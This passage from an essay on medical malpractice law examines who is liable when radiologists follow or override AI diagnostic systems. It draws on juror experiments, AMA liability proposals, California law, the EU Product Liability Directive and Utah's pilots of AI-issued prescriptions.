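Froomkin and colleagues are wary of the duty they predict. They write that a doctor who overrides a system with a much better record would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", so the law would push doctors to defer even when they had good reasons not to. If hospitals then left diagnosis to machines, people might no longer have the skill to notice the machines' mistakes. They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation, so that a hospital using only a machine would be negligent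 however good the machine was. They also consider milder changes, such as bringing back the locality rule or exempting machine learning from parts of malpractice law. They concede that hospitals would still have a financial reason to replace doctors even if the legal one disappeared.

The proposal doesn't settle whether a doctor should be liable when her participation makes the result worse. If she is liable for every mistaken override, she will approve whatever the system recommends, and her participation will not be very meaningful. But if she is never liable, a patient harmed because she overturned the system's correct diagnosis will bear the loss under a rule that mainly benefits future patients. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say it will need further rules. Courts could perhaps accept safer kinds of participation, such as independent readings of a random share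 of scans.

### Why Berz thinks better statistics are not enough

Berz, who writes about English law, argues that failing to defer to a system with a better record does not by itself make a doctor negligent. One reason is that systems may do worse in real clinics than in tests. Her more basic reason is that the legal question is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and a system's average accuracy does not answer it.

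She would have the duty depend on two stages of transparency, which the table applies to the radiologist.

| Stage | What Berz requires | What it might mean for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment transparency | Information about the system before anyone adopts it | The hospital knows which patients the developer tested it on and how it performed on different groups |
| Post-deployment interpretability | Help with interpreting each output | The system marks the part of the image behind its rating and shows how sure it is |

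On this view, a doctor has a duty to use or follow a system only if her institution has endorsed it and she has enough information to judge whether its output makes sense for her patient. A radiologist who finds an impressive program online would have no duty to use it, and might not be allowed to. Berz's framework also shifts some of the work of justifying a system's use from individual doctors to the people who design, approve and endorse it.

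Berz would probably agree with Froomkin and colleagues in many cases. English courts often rely on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and they expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. If NICE recommended a system, and the hospital had tested it and trained its staff, a radiologist who ignored it without a reason would struggle to defend that decision on either view.

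If a system has an excellent record but cannot be interpreted, Berz's framework would excuse a radiologist for not following it. The *Bolitho* test might not, because courts have used it to examine doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor had not sent a patient with a head injury back to hospital. The risk was small, but the possible harm was so serious that the court found the decision indefensible, even though an expert witness supported it. A patient could similarly argue that it is illogical to ignore a system that catches many more cancers merely because nobody can explain its ratings, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

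Berz's requirement of institutional endorsement is the more convincing of the two. A hospital can test a system on its own past scans, which a single radiologist can't do. But once a hospital has done this properly, its main reason for using the system is the system's better results, so the duty still rests on statistics. The case for interpretability is stronger when the patient is unusual and the system's record may not apply to her.

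A patient who sues because a hospital did not use an expert system must also prove causation, by showing that the system would probably have found her cancer. Her lawyer could run the old scan through the version that was on sale when the radiologist read it. A later version would not be a fair test, because it may find tumours that no system could have found at the time.

If the hospital did use a system, the patient needs to know what the system reported. Berz argues that when a party fails to keep or disclose information within its control, courts may draw inferences against it. A hospital that had deleted the system's rating could not benefit from the missing evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* recommends recording which version of the model ran, what it reported and how uncertain it was. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at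 least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Six months is too short for many cancer patients, who may not learn of a missed tumour until a year or two later.

### How jurors treat a radiologist who disagreed with the system

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. Jurors see a scan after someone has pointed out what the radiologist missed, which may then look obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing something they can see themselves. Berlin also found that lawsuits over new imaging technologies were coming sooner after their introduction. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced,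 while the first over MRI came after only four.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how an AI system's findings affect jurors' judgments of a radiologist who missed an abnormality. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and some that the system had found it. Some also learned one of the system's error rates. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

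| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When no error rates were given, the share who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher if the system had found the bleed the radiologist missed than if there was no system. If the system had also missed the bleed, the share was only about six points lower than with no system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

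Some of this penalty may be fair, because a radiologist who has received an alarm has a reason to look again, and dismissing it may be worse than overlooking a bleed that was never flagged. But some participants probably assumed the system was nearly always right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests people tend to think AI is "magic" and makes no mistakes.

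Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the case of the brain bleed, but it is unclear whether it made the jurors' judgements more accurate. If half of a system's alarms are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to be careful. The other figure, that 1% of the system's clear results are wrong, is also easy to misread. Suppose a system flags 20 of 1,000 scans and is right about ten of them. If 1% of the 980 scans it clears contain a bleed, it misses about ten more. This system has both of the error rates in the experiment, yet it finds only half of the bleeds. Jurors who hear the 1% figure might reasonably think the system is much better than that. A court could help them by giving the number of bleeds found and missed along with the percentages.

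### The incentive to agree

A radiologist who knows how jurors react has a reason to follow the system's alarms. Suppose the system flags 100 lung scans as cancer, she thinks all of them are harmless, and she is right about 95. If she overrides it every time, five patients will have a missed cancer and a record showing that the system found it. If she orders biopsies instead, 95 people will have a needle put into a healthy lung, but few of them are likely to sue over a recommended precaution. With a 5% chance of cancer, even a patient who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy would do better to wait, so the radiologist's legal interest conflicts with what her patients would want.

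In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you", and patients face anxiety, discomfort and further tests as a result. Froomkin and colleagues expected the law to discourage doctors from disagreeing with systems once the systems outperformed them. The experiment suggests this could happen sooner, because participants penalised the radiologist for disagreeing without being told that the system was better than she was.

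The same team then looked for a way to reduce the penalty. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the system's result, and the rest read that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing it.

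*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. These counts imply a true difference of between about 11 and 33 percentage points. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty.

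The study doesn't show whether participants were impressed by the second look or by the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the system's result. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the result, would help separate the two explanations. If the independent opinion is what matters, a hospital could protect its radiologists cheaply by having them record a first impression. The legal benefit might be larger than the medical one, since judging first did not make physicians noticeably more accurate in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

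All these participants read a short description and gave an opinion. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, which could make the penalty larger or smaller. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the system has also missed the abnormality. The results probably still matter, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and lawyers on both sides have to guess what a jury would do.

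### Who wants the liability moved

In the American Medical Association's survey, doctors ranked a clear liability framework first among the regulatory actions that would make them trust AI tools more. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected to bear the legal responsibility for an AI system's errors themselves, while another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. Only four countries in the World Health Organization's European region had liability standards for AI in health care, according to a 2025 WHO survey cited by Becker's Hospital Review.

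In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted the principle that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). On 13 October, it released a framework for AI agents that would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Later that month, it proposed dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems. The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms under which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

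In November the association went further and decided to campaign for laws that protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the association also wants to protect doctors who use a tool as intended if it injures a patient. Under its proposals, developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors.

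Much of this is reasonable. A doctor has little control over a mistake if her hospital makes her use a system and she cannot tell that it is working from last month's laboratory results. But the association wants doctors to keep the final decision and to be protected whether or not they follow a system. If the laws it is asking for were broad enough, a radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm without looking at the scan might escape liability. Under the association's own October principle, she should be liable, because she had the authority to act on the alarm and could easily have prevented the harm.

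Under a narrower law, disagreeing with a system might not be negligent in itself. The patient would then have to show that the radiologist had poor reasons for disagreeing or had not examined the scan properly. Doctors would have less incentive to agree with every alarm, but they would still be liable for carelessness.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to detect flaws in systems whose workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods of evaluation and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The developer is best placed to find a fault that affects every customer, but only the hospital can easily compare the system's ratings with its own patients' biopsies.

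### Licences, defects and autonomy

Contracts may determine who is liable before any of these proposals becomes law. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a program that screened people for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A licence term that makes the doctor responsible for the decision makes sense if she really does decide, but less so if the hospital tells her to follow the system or she has only ten seconds to check each result. In those cases, the developer keeps the legal advantage of having a human decision-maker, although she decides very little. The patient has probably never seen the licence.

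California has ruled out a different defence. Since January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party shares the fault. Companies therefore cannot use a responsibility gap as an excuse, but the law does not make them liable for every error. It would probably not have changed the result in Alabama, where the developer relied on the doctors' authority rather than the machine's autonomy.

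California also passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI tools, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. This should help a radiologist who has good reasons to override a system. It may also expose her to more liability, since a doctor who was free to disagree will find it harder to say she had no choice.

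The European Union has made it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A European developer in the Alabama developer's position therefore could not rely on its licence alone, though it might still argue that the program was safe enough as an aid to doctors.

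The table shows how this affects the woman whose cancer the system missed after a scanner update, even though the hospital had been careful. It lists whom she could sue in a country that applies the new directive.

| Defendant | What she would have to show | Her chances |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have caught the error | Poor, because nobody could see the pattern |
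| Hospital | It chose, tested or monitored the system carelessly | Poor, because it did these things well |
| Developer of the system | The system was defective | Uncertain, because people may not be entitled to expect it to cope with every update |
| Manufacturer of the scanner | The update made the scanner defective | Better, because the update introduced the fault |

The manufacturers would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may abolish this defence. The scanner's manufacturer would struggle to use it, because comparing images from before and after the update would have revealed the pattern. So she might well receive compensation even though nobody is to blame.

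A patient whose cancer is missed by an expert system might get no compensation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a system that never misses a cancer. If the developer states that its system misses one cancer in ten, and that rate is accurate, the patient will find it hard to show a defect. If her radiologist was also careful, she has no claim for negligence either. Only a no-fault scheme, which pays patients for medical injuries whether or not anyone did wrong, would be likely to compensate her.

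Patients in the EU who want to sue a doctor or hospital must still rely mainly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it. Berz criticises the proposal for assuming that doctors who act on AI advice raise no special liability problems. She thinks it is far from obvious that doctors can question a system whose reasoning is hidden from them and then take responsibility for what it recommends.

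### Prescriptions without a doctor's decision

All these rules become simpler in one respect if no doctor makes the decision, because the developer can't say that a doctor did. In one Utah pilot of this approach, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system, so an injured patient is more likely to be paid than if she had to rely on a young company's own money.

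A second pilot began in October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that a system from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

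This is close to how a hospital might gradually reduce oversight of a system that reads scans. The early stages will reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system makes a serious error with one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such error is 63% among the first 100 patients and 99% among the first 500. If the error rate is one in 1,000, the chances are only about 10% and 39%. Acne creams are therefore a sensible place to start, since a rare error will seldom do lasting harm.

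The stages may also change who is liable. While a physician approves each prescription, a patient can claim that the physician was careless. After the 500th patient, most prescriptions won't have a physician's approval, and patients who receive them will have to claim against the company, for a defective product or for careless testing and monitoring. If Utah extends such pilots to drugs that can kill, it should make sure the company has enough insurance before allowing prescriptions without a physician's approval.
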